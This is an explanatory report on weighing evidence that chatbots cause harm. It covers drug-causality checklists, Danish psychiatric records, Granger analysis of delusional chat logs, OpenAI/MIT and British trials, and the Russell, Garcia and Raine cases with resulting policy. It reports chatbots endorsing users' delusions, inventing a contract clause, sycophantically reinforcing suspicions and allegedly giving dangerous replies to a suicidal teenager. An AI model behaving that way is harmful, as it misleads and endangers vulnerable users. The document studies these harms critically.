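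The calculation can't produce a rate because it doesn't use the number of users. The ratio does correct for some differences in reporting. If A's users are five times as likely to complain about everything, both numbers in A's row are five times as large and the ratio doesn't change. But if news coverage doubles only the reports of delusions involving A, the ratio doubles too.

The ratio can also rise when nothing about delusions has changed. If the company behind A fixes its billing system and the other reports fall from 540 to 270, the ratio doubles from 3.8 to 7.6, and A looks more dangerous even though fewer people are complaining about it. Anyone who uses this method should look at the four counts as well as the ratio.

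A high ratio also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the delusions. Chatbot A might be a companionship app that attracts people who are already isolated or unwell. Investigators can start with the 60 reports, provided they can still reach the people who wrote them and ask for their logs.

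## Testing whether the AI caused the change

Investigators who have a person's testimony and chat log can ask whether the chatbot changed that person, or whether it causes such changes on average among its users. The answers may differ. A drug that is harmless to most patients can still kill one of them, and a drug that raises blood pressure on average may not have caused a particular patient's stroke.

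### Criteria for suspected drug reactions

Doctors who suspect that a drug harmed a patient can't observe the same patient without the drug, so they use checklists. The best-known one, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, has ten questions, each worth between −1 and 2 points. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and anything lower "doubtful". Assessors using the WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, choose a category such as "certain", "probable" or "possible" without adding up points. They can choose "probable" only if other causes are unlikely.

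In both systems, assessors check whether the problem began after the patient took the drug, whether it improved when they stopped, whether it returned when they resumed, and what else could explain it. Naranjo's checklist also includes whether a higher dose made it worse. Most of these checks also apply to chatbots, with amount of use in place of dose.

Suppose the surveyor shares his log and medical record, and his daughter has kept a diary:

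| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | He sends about 15 messages a day about gardening and tax | Log |
| February 5 | He starts a course of steroids, which occasionally cause psychosis | Medical record |
| February 10 | He complains about vans blocking his drive, and the chatbot suggests they may be watching him | Log |
| February 24 | He writes that he is certain of it, in one of 140 messages that day | Log |
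| March 1 | He finishes the steroids and goes to stay with his daughter, without the chatbot | Medical record, diary |
| March 12 | He tells her he overreacted | Diary |
| March 15 | He goes home and starts chatting again | Log |
| March 19 | He writes that he is certain again | Log |

His case scores 6 on Naranjo's checklist, which counts as "probable". It gets 2 points because the belief appeared after the chatbot suggested it, 1 because the belief faded when he stopped using the chatbot, and 2 because it returned when he resumed. The case also gets 1 point because the belief was strongest when he chatted most, and 1 because the log shows that he expressed it. It loses 1 because there are other possible causes. The remaining four questions, such as whether a blood test found toxic levels of the drug, score 0.

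That score is too generous. The steroids are an unlikely explanation for the relapse, because he had finished them two weeks earlier. But when he went to his daughter's, he left behind the vans and an empty house as well as the chatbot, and he returned to all three when he went home. Without the 3 points for stopping and resuming, his total is 3, or "possible". An assessor using the WHO-UMC system would probably also choose "possible", since being alone in a street full of vans could explain the same pattern.

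The point for amount of use is doubtful too. A doctor normally sets a drug's dose, but the surveyor decided for himself how much to chat, and he may have sent 140 messages because he was already frightened.

The break would have been more informative if he had stayed at home and changed nothing except his chatbot use. Nobody should ask him to start again to see whether the delusion returns, so investigators have to look for breaks that happened for other reasons, such as a holiday, a broken phone or a cancelled subscription. Even these may not show whether the chatbot caused the change, because a belief can outlast the conversations that produced it, and stopping can't undo a decision such as resigning from a job.

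Real cases often have several causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and deterioration, but not as the primary cause. For such a patient, it makes more sense to ask whether the illness would have been as severe without the chatbot than to look for a single cause.

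### When one anecdote is enough

Aronson and Hauben argued in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (2006) that a single report can sometimes prove that a drug caused harm. They described four kinds of case:

- The drug or a product of its breakdown is present in the damaged tissue.
- The injury has a location or pattern specific to the drug.
- Physical or chemical tests demonstrate the damage or malfunction.
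- The patient has an infection from an organism that came with the drug.

A kidney stone made of the drug, for example, needs no control group. The harm contains physical evidence of where it came from.

A chatbot can leave a similar trace in what a person writes. Suppose the nurse claims a payment in her resignation letter under "clause 14b" of her contract. No such clause exists, and her log shows that the chatbot invented it an hour earlier. This almost proves that the clause came from the chatbot, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot made her resign, since she may have already decided to and only wanted help with the letter. The evidence that it did would be much stronger if she had also texted her sister that night that she could afford to leave only because of clause 14b.

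The tenant's case can't meet this standard, because an answer that omits something leaves no distinctive trace in what he does next. Delusions are difficult for another reason. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, point out that television and radio have shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. The surveyor's notebook might repeat the chatbot's phrases word for word, which would show where he got the story about the vans, but he might still have developed a different delusion that spring without the chatbot.

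### Danish psychiatric records

Medical records are a third source, alongside the user's account and the log. They are particularly useful for testing other explanations because they list diagnoses, medication and earlier episodes. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. According to Fortune (2026), there were nearly 54,000 patients.

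According to PsyPost, the search allowed for misspellings such as "ChatJPT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements. They identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, which affected 11 patients.

Clinicians write such notes during treatment, so later publicity or a lawsuit can't have influenced the notes. But a note about a chatbot may only repeat what the patient or a relative said, and it doesn't show what the chatbot wrote. The 38 patients are 0.07% of those whose records the researchers searched, but this isn't a rate of harm, because the search had the same limitation as the one in Tennessee.

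In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard argues that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The warning is sensible, but the patient records are weak evidence that chatbots caused harm, because these patients were already ill and their delusions might have worsened anyway. The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time, but so did chatbot use, and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that reports of "AI-associated psychosis" can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

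### Whether the user or the chatbot drives the delusion

Mehta and colleagues, of the SPIRALS group, used Granger causality to try to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's in the 19 users' logs that Moore and colleagues had coded. The chatbot "Granger-causes" the user's messages if its past messages and the user's together predict the user's next message better than the user's past messages alone. This shows an order in time that is consistent with causation but doesn't prove it.

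In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and the effect then fades. For each speaker, the model has the form:

log-odds that the next message is delusional = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

One z stands for the accumulated influence of the speaker's own delusional messages and the other for that of the other party's. Each z rises with a new delusional message and then decays. β determines how strongly that influence affects the next message. The results were:

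| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The last column converts the paper's average log-odds into odds. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer, and its strongest influence was on its own later replies. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, the model fitted the logs significantly worse. This is evidence that the chatbots affected how the delusions developed, rather than only echoing them.

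The labels are a weak point. Human raters agreed with only 67% of the LLM judge's decisions to label a user's message delusional, and the judge missed about a fifth of the messages they considered delusional. For example, the surveyor might write "funny how they always know when I'm home". If the judge misses the hint, the chatbot replies that he is under surveillance, and he then says so himself, the model attributes his statement partly to the chatbot, although he may have believed it already.

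The judge also saw the preceding messages, so a chatbot's endorsement may have made the judge more likely to label the user's next message delusional. Hiding the chatbot's replies from the judge and labelling the users' messages again would show how much the replies affected the labels.

Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to test the effect on users by prolonging their delusions. But researchers can test how a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones without involving anyone. They could replay a conversation twice, once with the chatbot's original endorsement and once with a correction in its place, and compare the chatbot's replies that follow.

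A log can also contain harmful influence without any false statements. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* shows mathematically that a chatbot limited to true statements can still cause a delusional spiral by presenting only facts that support the user's suspicion.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The experiments on sycophantic advice and biased writing assistants used random assignment to measure average effects, but only for brief interactions. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial alongside a study of ordinary ChatGPT use.

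In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use by running automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional content. They also surveyed 4,076 users and linked the answers to the users' accounts. They could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 of these users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend sought support and expressed affection in a larger share of their conversations, so users' reports broadly matched their behaviour.

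Some heavy users' conversations with ChatGPT became more emotional over time, while others' became less so. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in these people's lives had caused the changes.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three types of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). The table shows the estimated effects on three of the four outcomes after adjusting for time spent chatting. Negative numbers are improvements.

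| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice vs text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice vs text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal vs free choice of topic | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These effects are small for outcomes measured on scales of four or five points. Neither voice had a statistically significant effect on the fourth outcome, how much people socialised with others.

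On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible explanations. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial, and those who left may have reacted differently. The researchers didn't measure dependence until participants had used ChatGPT for a week, so they would have missed any that developed in the first few days.

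Adjusting for time spent chatting causes a further problem, because the type of chatbot affected that time. People given the chatbot with an engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for people given the text chatbot. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes some of that harm from the comparison. An unadjusted analysis would show the overall effect of giving people the voice.

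### Heavy use and reverse causation

By the end of the trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to heavy use, so distress may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, as may also be the case with companionship on Character.AI.

In the trial, people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), which is some evidence of reverse causation. Longer use was also associated with a decline in socialising during the trial (−0.22), and it still predicted less socialising at the end after the researchers adjusted for how much people socialised at the start. That makes reverse causation less likely to be the whole explanation, but events during the trial could also have contributed. For example, someone whose relationship ended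 in the second week might have both seen fewer people and used ChatGPT more.

Ordinary usage data can misleadingly suggest that voice chats cause emotional use. On the platform, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people didn't choose between voice and text, text conversations were generally more emotional. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional connection choose voice.

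Much of the wider evidence is also correlational. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use correlates with mental health symptoms. Researchers could better test whether chatbot use causes these symptoms by randomly giving some heavy users a daily time limit and comparing them with heavy users who have no limit.

### A British trial of relationship-seeking AI

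In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. This gave them five versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences.

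They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

Relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional health compared with relationship-avoiding ones (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). They did increase people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100, and their wish for AI companionship by about 6 points. They were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

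Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on how relationship-seeking they were, and the typical 2025 model was fairly close to that moderate level.

People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats replaced something more beneficial rather than directly harming people. Their explanation relies on a comparison with 1,506 people in a separate study who had chatted only once, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

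The researchers also looked at individual participants and found that about 23% increasingly missed the AI while liking it less. They call this a sign of dependency forming, though it is not a clinical diagnosis. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed this pattern.

This result also helps explain why an average can't show whether the AI caused the pattern in a particular person. It implies that about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking version showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with an avoiding version. If the relationship-seeking versions never prevented the pattern in anyone, they caused it in about one in six of their users who showed it. The other five in six would have shown it anyway, and the trial doesn't show who belongs to which group.

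The title of a 2026 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues states that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel "more effortful and less satisfying over time".

### How an average can hide serious harm

Suppose a trial gives a chatbot to 1,000 people and measures their well-being on a scale from 0 to 100. 990 of them score half a point higher than they would have without it, and the other 10 score 45 points lower. The gains total 495 points and the losses total 450, so the average effect is a gain of 0.045 points. The chatbot appears to make no difference, although it has severely harmed one person in a hundred.

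The same could be true of a real trial. If relationship-seeking AI had worsened the emotional health of one participant in a hundred by two standard deviations, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the interval that Kirk and colleagues reported. Their results don't show that this happened, but the average can't rule it out.

Researchers can look for such harm by counting how many people in each group got much worse. In the example, 10 people in the chatbot group lost 45 points, and if nobody in a comparison group of 1,000 did, the difference would be obvious. As with surveys, this doesn't work for very rare harm. If a chatbot triggers a crisis in one user in 10,000, a group of 1,000 will probably include nobody affected, although the same rate among 800 million users would affect 80,000 people.

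When a harm is rare, researchers could start with the people who were harmed. In a case-control study, they would ask patients with a first episode of psychosis, and similar people without one, for their chatbot logs from the preceding months. If the patients had used chatbots more than the comparison group before their first symptoms, or had received more replies endorsing false beliefs, that would be evidence of a link. Early symptoms can also lead people to chat more, so the researchers would need to date the onset from medical records and relatives' accounts.

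## How paired evidence has been used in policy

In September 2022 a coroner in London found that posts on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old girl. Officials have since handled deaths linked to chatbots in a similar way. A family describes what happened, lawyers obtain the records, and politicians cite the case when they propose new rules. The order of events is easy to establish, but showing that the evidence influenced the rules requires a document that connects the two, such as a minister's letter or speech.

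### The inquest into Molly Russell

Molly Russell died in November 2017. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Molly's Inquest* gives a day-by-day account of the inquest, the hearing at which a coroner established how she died. Her father, Ian Russell, told the court what she had been like and how shocked he was that such "hideous" material was so readily available. The deputy head of her school had not known that Molly could see so much of it. Both witnesses could describe Molly but didn't know what she had been looking at.

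The companies' records filled part of that gap. In her last six months, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram. Of these, 2,100 (13%, or more than 11 a day) related to depression, self-harm or suicide.

The 13% figure covers only posts that Molly had reacted to. *A family's battle against the tech giants* (Varney, 2022), written by the family's solicitor, explains that Meta, which owns Instagram, disclosed no others. Molly must have scrolled past many more posts, and nobody outside Meta could tell how many of those were about self-harm. Pinterest disclosed what Molly had seen, when she saw it and whether she had saved it, enlarged it or paused on it. The court also saw an email in which Pinterest offered her "10 depression pins you might like". The email is direct evidence that Pinterest's system was promoting such material to her, which a count of liked posts can't provide.

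Even with the records, witnesses disagreed about whether the material was harmful. Meta's head of health and wellbeing said that the posts Molly viewed were safe and often a "cry for help", while a Pinterest executive admitted that his site had not been safe. Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist who examined the material for the court, thought it had probably put her at risk.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* reports that he found the material probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He did not have to decide whether she would have lived had she not seen it. Her family said that platforms had been "formally held responsible", which goes further than the finding, since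 an inquest can't determine legal liability.

Walker then sent a formal report on preventing future deaths to the government and four companies. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022) lists his recommendations, which included age checks, separate platforms for adults and children, and an independent regulator. Recipients must reply within 56 days, but they can decline to act if they explain why. Ian Russell called the companies' replies "underwhelming", according to The Star's *Bereaved UK father criticises social media firms' response to tragedy* (2023).

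### From the inquest to British law

The government replied on the 56th day. Donelan (2022), the minister responsible, wrote that the case showed why it was so important to hold platforms to account. But her main answer to the coroner was the Online Safety Bill, which the government had introduced six months before the inquest. The inquest may have strengthened support for the bill, but it can't have been the reason for introducing it.

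There is better evidence that the case influenced a later amendment on access to data. In July 2023 Lord Parkinson, then the minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, proposed letting Ofcom, the regulator, require a company to disclose what a dead child had viewed, how the child came across it and what part algorithms played. In the debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2023), he thanked Molly's family and four others for describing their struggle to get such information. Meta had not disclosed what Molly viewed. The family's best-documented effect on the law therefore came from being unable to get these records, rather than from the 2,100 posts.

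Coroners have used these powers unevenly. Ofcom's *Section 101 requests and section 163 of the Online Safety Act* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, reports that coroners made 13 requests for a child's data from April 2024 to late May 2026, and that companies provided at least some of the data each time. From September 2025, coroners could also ask Ofcom to order a company not to delete data. They made 119 such requests, and companies complied with all of them. Each request seems to cover one service, so several can concern the same child. Coroners made 44 of the 119 requests in March 2026 and none in April or May. Ofcom can also write an expert report for a coroner on how a company's systems work, but it had not yet issued one.

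Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned for the powers, told the Lords in January 2026 that coroners were not routinely using them (transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She spoke for parents including Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools Sweeney died in 2022. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) describes his case. The final inquest hearing lasted less than half an hour. TikTok had refused to give a police officer Jools's data without a court order, which she could not obtain. In July 2026 the High Court ordered a new inquest, partly because the first had not looked closely enough at his use of social media.

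By then Parliament had passed what campaigners call Jools' Law. Coroners will have to notify Ofcom when a child aged 5 to 17 dies, and companies will have to keep the child's data for at least six months. The duty will not apply if the death needs no investigation or if the coroner decides that the child's internet use is irrelevant. This part of the law was not yet in force in July 2026.

This system only partly covers chatbots. The Online Safety Act applies to some of them, such as those that search the web, but Parliament designed it mainly for social media and search engines. In February 2026 the government announced plans to bring AI chatbots under the Act, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer pledges faster action on children's online safety to close tech loopholes*.

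It is also unclear how much the Act has protected children so far. In November 2026 the chair of a Lords committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child-safety duties began (Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)).

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, in Florida. Garcia could describe how he had withdrawn from family life, and his messages showed his attachment to one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but she said only that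 she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage.

At that stage, a US judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so the ruling doesn't show that the judge found the messages convincing. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18, as Moore and colleagues note.

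Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had not known what he was discussing with ChatGPT, so almost everything they allege about the conversations comes from his chat log. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

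OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and argued in its November 2025 reply to the court that a full reading of the log supports its position. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of the company's main points: ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

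The two sides' counts are compatible. A reply that refers someone to a suicide helpline will often contain the word "suicide", so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the 100 or more referrals. ChatGPT also tends to write much more than its users. It mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did in total, but if it wrote 11 words for each of his, as it did with Allan Brooks, it mentioned suicide only about half as often per word.

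Counting referrals is no better a measure. A chatbot could refer someone to a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between. The Raines quote replies that they say were dangerous. It would be more informative to classify every reply to messages in which Adam expressed suicidal thoughts as discouraging self-harm, encouraging it or doing neither. Moore and colleagues did this with the logs they collected.

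Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* also connects Adam's use to a change in OpenAI's rules for its models. They allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told ChatGPT to take extra care instead. They say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and that ten times as many messages contained self-harm language. If "a few dozen" means 30 to 40, his total use rose roughly eight- to tenfold, so the proportion of messages about self-harm may have barely changed. These figures could show that he became much more dependent on ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence that the new rules moved his conversations towards self-harm. A comparison with other users before and after the same date would be a better test.

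The flagged messages bear on what OpenAI could have known. If the allegation is correct, the company's system detected signs of danger while Adam was still alive. A court could consider this important even if nobody could establish how common such conversations were.

On the day parents sued OpenAI over their teenager's suicide, the company announced that it was working to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). The timing suggests a connection, although OpenAI may have begun the work earlier. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, including one on behalf of Brooks.

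### The Senate, the FTC and the states

On September 16, 2025, Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and an anonymous mother from Texas testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Raine described his son and repeated the figure of 1,275 mentions of suicide. Senators also heard from the American Psychological Association and from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that had tested chatbots by posing as teenagers. The parents' testimony showed how serious the harm could be, and the tests suggested that other teenagers could receive similar replies, but neither showed how many teenagers had received them.

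This hearing was one of five that Congress held in 2025 on chatbots and mental health, according to Moore and colleagues. Six weeks later, two senators from the subcommittee introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The hearing probably helped the bill, but the evidence supports a ban less clearly than it would support a duty to handle suicidal messages safely.

On September 11, shortly before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. The commission had already received consumer complaints about chatbots. The orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but Commissioner Mark Meador linked them to a particular case by discussing Adam Raine's logs in a statement supporting the inquiry.

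The orders could produce figures that families cannot obtain, such as how many minors use each product and how often its safety systems intervene. But such inquiries can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their states, also warned AI companies that they would "answer for it" if their products harmed children, Axios reported. In December, 42 sent a second letter, which Moore and colleagues quote, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked companies for independent audits, procedures for reporting incidents and warnings to users who had received harmful replies. The letter relied largely on published accounts of deaths and delusions. Those accounts were a reasonable basis for asking questions, and the audits and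 incident reports would have provided the missing data. But a letter can't compel a company to comply, so the attorneys general would have to sue or persuade legislators to act.

California went further with SB 243, which its governor signed in October 2025. Garcia had testified for the bill. Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots have had to maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal users and publish details of it. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People who are injured because a company broke the law can sue the company.

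From July 2027, these companies must also report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This will be one of the first official counts to result from the chatbot cases. The count could mislead, because a company whose system misses most suicidal messages will report few referrals and may look safer than one whose system catches them.

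### When stories persuade more than statistics

Legislators who hear a parent describe a child's death may give that account more weight than it deserves as evidence of how common such deaths are. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 studies, found that statistics were more persuasive when people had little emotional involvement, while stories were more persuasive when the issue involved a severe threat, concerned health or affected people personally.

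A hearing on chatbots and teenage suicide involves a severe threat to health, and senators who are parents may also feel personally affected. But most of the studies measured how ordinary people reacted to short written messages. Legislators have staff, hear from several witnesses and have weeks to reconsider, so the effect on them could be smaller. It could also be larger, because a grieving parent in the same room is far more vivid than a paragraph about a stranger.

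An earlier meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues (2015) suggests that statistics influence beliefs and attitudes more than stories do, while stories have more influence on what people intend to do. If this also holds for legislators, a parent's testimony might do more to make them act than to change their view of the facts.

It is sometimes reasonable to be persuaded by a story. One authentic log can show that a chatbot can encourage a suicidal teenager, and a national average would be less useful for that purpose. But it is a mistake to treat the same log as evidence of how often this happens. A committee could reduce this risk by asking each witness how the case came to light and what is known about users to whom it did not happen.

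### Acting early on severe accounts

The main argument for acting on a few severe accounts is that waiting for better evidence can also cause harm. This approach succeeded in 1999, when US health officials recommended suspending RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, after 15 reports of bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies confirmed the link and estimated roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. The trials before approval had been too small to establish this risk.

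The opposite mistake had begun a year earlier, when Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper about 12 children that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. In the meantime, the share of young children in England who received the MMR vaccine fell from about 92% to 80%, and measles returned. In both cases the first evidence came from a small number of children, and later comparisons with other children showed which concern was justified.

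How much evidence officials need before acting depends on what they plan to do. Suppose p is the probability that a chatbot causes the harm, B is the net benefit of a rule if it does, and C is the net cost of the rule if it doesn't. The rule is worth adopting when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a crisis message has a net benefit of 100 and a cost of 1, it is worth adopting when the probability is above about 1%. If a ban for all minors has the same net benefit but a cost of 60, the probability must be above 37.5%. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the real values, but they show why the same account might justify a crisis message without justifying a ban. A rule that officials can easily reverse also needs less evidence, provided someone checks later whether it worked.

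### Unrepresentative cases and costly remedies

Cases that reach a court or a hearing usually involve a death, a family willing to speak publicly and a log that survived. Such cases may not be typical even of serious harm. A rule based on cases of teenagers who died might not help an adult like the surveyor, or the tenant whose chatbot left out a free appeal. Open Rights Group's *Molly Russell inquest and the online platforms debate* raised a related concern about making policy in response to one tragedy, although the group accepted that there were good reasons to regulate content about suicide.

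Public anger can also produce the wrong remedy. In The Independent's *Online outrage is driving rapid social media law changes, says campaigner*, Baroness Kidron argued that campaigners are "winning the outrage" but not the argument. She expected the British government to ban under-16s from social media without thinking it through, and wanted a "better answer" that addressed the causes of harm without cutting children off from the internet. She had nevertheless voted for a ban because she thought children needed some protection.

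A ban or strict limit could also take away something useful. In surveys, most young people who use chatbots for emotional support say the advice is helpful. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. The trial shows that a rule against all emotional conversations with chatbots could do harm, but not that ChatGPT or Character.AI helps such people, because the chatbot it tested was designed for treatment. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* describes one of the Raines' requests as a feature that ends any conversation in which self-harm or suicide comes up. This feature might prevent dangerous replies, but it could also cut off someone who has told nobody else.

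Another drawback is surveillance, because a company has to scan everyone's private conversations to detect people in danger. Stanford HAI reports that Moore and colleagues recommend considering detection filters, clear standards for flagging sensitive conversations and rules for responding to a crisis, but acknowledge that privacy concerns could hinder these measures.

False alarms make the problem worse. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A system that correctly flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 4 million wrongly. Showing all five million a helpline number would do little harm, but sending the police to their homes could do great harm, both to the people wrongly flagged and to people in distress who then stopped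 confiding in anyone. At the time of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI said that, to protect users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

### Who controls the records

Companies can answer a family's account with data the family has never seen. Garcia told senators that she had not been allowed to read her son's final messages because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets. In the Russell case, the family waited until September 2020 for Meta's first disclosure, and Meta withheld more than 1,200 posts until less than a month before the inquest. According to Varney, these posts included some of the most disturbing videos shown in court.

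OpenAI's position is somewhat different because the Raines have Adam's log. OpenAI could reasonably object that they had quoted the worst passages. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, which protects Adam's privacy but prevents the public from checking either side's description of them. Even with the full log, the Raines can't find out how ChatGPT replied to other teenagers in similar conversations. OpenAI can, and it decides which figures about those replies to publish.

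Companies also have legitimate reasons to be cautious about disclosing data. Lord Allan, a former Facebook executive, described three obstacles in a 2023 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Lawyers worry that a voluntary disclosure could break the law, including a US law that restricts sharing the contents of communications. Staff fear that disclosing a dead child's messages could distress other people who appear in them. And some companies don't want to reveal what happened on their platforms. He argued that a legal order removes the legal risk and makes a company's reluctance irrelevant, since it no longer has a choice. The risk of distressing other people remains, and regulators and coroners have to deal with it by controlling who sees the data.

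Critics think the embarrassment is often decisive. Babbs, of the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, argues that the coroner might not have been able to reach his conclusion about Molly Russell if the companies had succeeded in avoiding disclosure. He is probably right, since the family's testimony alone couldn't have shown what the platforms had recommended to her.

An independent expert with access to the whole log could resolve many disputes of this kind. The two sides would agree in advance on what counts as encouraging or discouraging self-harm, and the expert would apply those definitions to every relevant reply. The Raines have made a broader request, that an independent monitor audit OpenAI every quarter. These audits would be most useful if the monitor chose which conversations to sample, because otherwise OpenAI would still control the comparison.

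### What reporting schemes would need to produce rates

Several proposals would make case collection more systematic. The most common model is adverse-event reporting, the system used for medicines. US drug companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the regulator within 15 days. A similar rule for chatbots could require a company to report any death, psychotic episode or suicide attempt that a user or relative links to its product. Dai and colleagues propose a related system in which users report problems themselves and an organisation looks for patterns in the reports.

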